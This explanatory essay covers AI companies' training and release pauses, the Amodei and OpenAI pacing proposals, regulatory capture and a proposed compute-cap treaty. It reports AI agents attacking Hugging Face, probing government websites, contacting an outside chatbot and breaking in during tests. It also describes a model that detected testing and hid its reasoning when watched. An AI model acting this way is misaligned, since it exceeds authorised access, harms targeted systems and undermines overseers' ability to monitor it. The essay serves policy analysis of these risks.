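| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining at least six weeks, until January 2027; releases until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |

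The companies held back largely because of specific incidents. OpenAI did so in August after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It stopped far more in September, within five days of finding that another agent had contacted an outside chatbot, though the Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Anthropic also had a specific failure to deal with, having found the three break-ins after reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

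A pause that follows an incident can end before anyone has answered the larger safety question. Rodriguez reports that researchers testing Astra found that, about half the time, it could detect that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The researchers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

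According to KTVU, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns that its researchers had raised. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to halt it, since customers do not want an agent that goes beyond what they authorised. Persuading a company to hold back a model is easier when the model has a fault that buyers would notice than when its only fault is that it might be dangerous later.

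Anthropic held Mythos back against its commercial interest. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that the decision had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic was responding to something the model could already do, and did not need an argument about future superintelligence to see the danger.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic's delay in November is the pause most likely to have resulted from argument. Amodei said no particular incident or concern prompted it, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". A few weeks earlier, METR had examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and thought AI itself was a large part of the reason. Employees had also been urging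 executives to pause, but nobody has shown that this caused the delay.

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic said it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It had commercial reasons as well as safety reasons to do this, because a thief who copied the weights could misuse the model and would also have a product that cost billions to develop. Tech Trenches, which found the delay in the prospectus, believes Anthropic's account, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble. But it objects that only Anthropic knows the original date and will decide when the work is good enough.

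Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before and many index funds had to buy them that day.

The delay gave Anthropic time to reorganise. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that over several months the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It now requires its most sensitive models to run on separate computers with tightly restricted access, and it is reviewing its training data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. If these changes last, they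 may matter more than the delay itself.

A six-week stop at one company delays AGI only slightly. In the earlier example with four equal companies and an average wait of two years, it adds about ten days to the average, while the same stop at all four adds the full six weeks. Ten days may be an overestimate, because Anthropic's smaller research projects continued. Rivals also kept going. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four frontier models since the middle of October, the last on 18 November.

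### What Amodei would do alone

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI models to be improved more slowly. Amodei attributed the recent acceleration mainly to AI helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of the kind that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models, by contrast, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gained a year or two and researchers used the time well. He had evidently come to agree with the advocates of delay that extra time was valuable,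 once there were models worth studying.

His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check whether it follows its own rules. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that evaluators at Anthropic get desks, badges and company laptops. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, those governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports.

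The evaluators slow nothing down themselves. They make it possible to check promises that do, which is the part missing from the earlier promises.

Amodei did not want American companies to slow down while Chinese companies continued. The Indian Express reports that he wanted to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he thought would leave more room to negotiate limits. Talks could begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later include a shared limit on the speed of development. A six-week delay would be consistent with this plan, since he puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most, but a much longer delay at one company would not.

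By 30 November Anthropic was working with its evaluators, and Amodei wanted legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is broader than the one Anthropic dropped in February, and it does not mention rivals. But it depends on the company changing its mind about its central belief, and there is no test that would require that change.

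The essay proposes five principles for a law:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train or internally use a new frontier model, as well as before they release it, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private bodies test the models, and the authorities can block a model that poses unacceptable risks.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
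5. The authorities can block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose the first generation of models takes 100 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, because the models do more of the work each time. Ten generations would take about 200 days. With a wait of 60 days between generations they would take about 740 days, and with 90 days about 1,010. The wait would slow progress less if a company kept improving its methods with older models in the meantime. Even so, the rule slows development only a little when each generation takes a year, and a great deal when each takes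 a week, which is when people most need the time.

Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. In the example above, this would stretch ten generations from 200 days to about 330. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work, and safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work, since a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful.

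### What OpenAI would do alone

A few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence can become, because even a perfectly aligned one might be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models passed each threshold of ability. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

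They suggest setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI will publish its own figures over time, although competitors could learn from them.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures from private code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A company could stay within a limit on perplexity while its models became much more capable in other ways.

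| Essay | What the company does alone | What it wants for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Lets outside evaluators work inside the company | Shared standards and limits on the rate of progress; later, agreements with authoritarian governments |
| Amodei, November | Delays one training run, waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and moves staff to safety | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, compulsory tests, and official power to block training and release |
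| Altman and Brockman, November | Publishes its perplexity figures | Limits on superintelligence relative to people, and proof of safeguards at each threshold |

In each case, the company alone takes the safety measures that delay it by days or weeks or reveal information, but it wants everyone to accept any measure that could make it lose the lead. We would expect this from the payoffs in a race even if the executives are completely sincere. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards.

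The two companies disagree about who should impose limits on developers. Altman and Brockman rely on shared standards and give governments no specific role. They also do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea". Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply.

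Companies have already tried a joint promise without enforcement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The accord may make it easier to see what companies are doing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei's November proposals go further, with compulsory tests and rules for models that companies use only internally.

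### Do such rules protect the large companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

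The economic reasoning is sound. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends 20 per cent. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the start-up Argil, made the same objection to Amodei's November essay. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that rules aimed at companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Altman's 2022 email about making it harder for new efforts to get funding shows that executives think about such effects.

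Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported exempting smaller firms from California's transparency law. That law places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His November principles likewise apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These exemptions protect most start-ups, including those that build products on other companies' models, but a start-up that wants to compete at the frontier would face the full cost of complying just as it became a serious rival.

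Other details make deliberate capture less likely. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield a company from liability. A large company seeking protection from competition and lawsuits would probably want one weak federal law that overrode the states and protected anyone who followed it. The waiting period would also hurt the leaders most, because it applies to new models that are much more capable than earlier ones, and competitors could catch up in the meantime.

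His policy on China fits the accusation better. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei and OpenAI support three export bills that would track Nvidia's AI chips abroad, restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips there for 18 months. Amodei also wants to stop Chinese companies from cheaply copying American models through distillation. These measures would give American companies more room to slow down, but also weaken competitors that offer similar models at lower prices.

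Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, shares Sacks's distrust of Anthropic's motives but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he notes that when Amodei asked for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to tell investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Sacks wanted less regulation, while Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. A company's self-interest is a reason to have someone else write the rules, but it doesn't show whether there should be rules.

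Le Pogam also asks who would restrain the officials with the power to switch a project off. Amodei's June proposal for blocking unsafe models partly addresses this, because it limits the power to four dangers and calls for protection against political favouritism. He did not say what that protection would be, so a government could still use the power against a company it disliked or spare one it favoured.

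### Rules that bind everyone

Rodriguez compares two kinds of compulsory rule, safety checkpoints and speed limits. Under a safety checkpoint, developers can go on building until a model shows a dangerous ability, and then have to prove that they can control it. This delays a safe model very little, but it depends on tests that models can increasingly recognise. By then the dangerous model also exists, and somebody could steal it. A speed limit applies earlier, for instance by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Such a cap becomes less effective as researchers find ways to do more with the same computing power.

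In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose capping computing power and restricting research. They want a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, govern it through an executive council and use incentives or sanctions to bring in other countries. People could keep using existing AI systems.

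The draft would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone could train a new model with fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that many operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many.

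Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and allow large groups of them only in monitored buildings. The largest group permitted elsewhere would be equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them reach the lower threshold in about a week but need two years to reach the upper one. A small hidden group of chips could therefore train a modest model but would take a long time to train a forbidden one. Scher and colleagues would also ban some research on better algorithms, which could undermine the limit.

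They admit that the agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They think the agreement is worth these drawbacks even if the chance of extinction is only 10 per cent. To show why both countries have to take part, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

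Amodei estimates a similar American lead but draws a different conclusion. He wants to extend the lead and use the time to build AI carefully, because he believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Scher and colleagues think nobody, including a regulator, knows how to align a superintelligence, so a longer lead would only decide who lost control of it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is still woefully inadequate, and that its strategy encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. The disagreement over the difficulty of alignment matters more here than the one over China.

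Binding rules still require persuasion, but of legislators rather than every leading company. If enough legislators vote for a law, it can bind a company that would have ruined a voluntary pause by refusing to join. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely, and Rodriguez says that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Legislators also find it harder to dismiss limits as a threat to the industry's survival when the heads of two leading companies ask for them.

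An international agreement brings back part of the original problem, because either the United States or China can prevent it by refusing. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, but they have drafted the full text, along with a version countries could introduce in stages, so that governments can act quickly if they change their minds. They also warn that delay could make the agreement harder to enforce, because inspectors will be less able to tell whether anyone is building a dangerous model as more places produce advanced chips and developers need fewer of them to build one.
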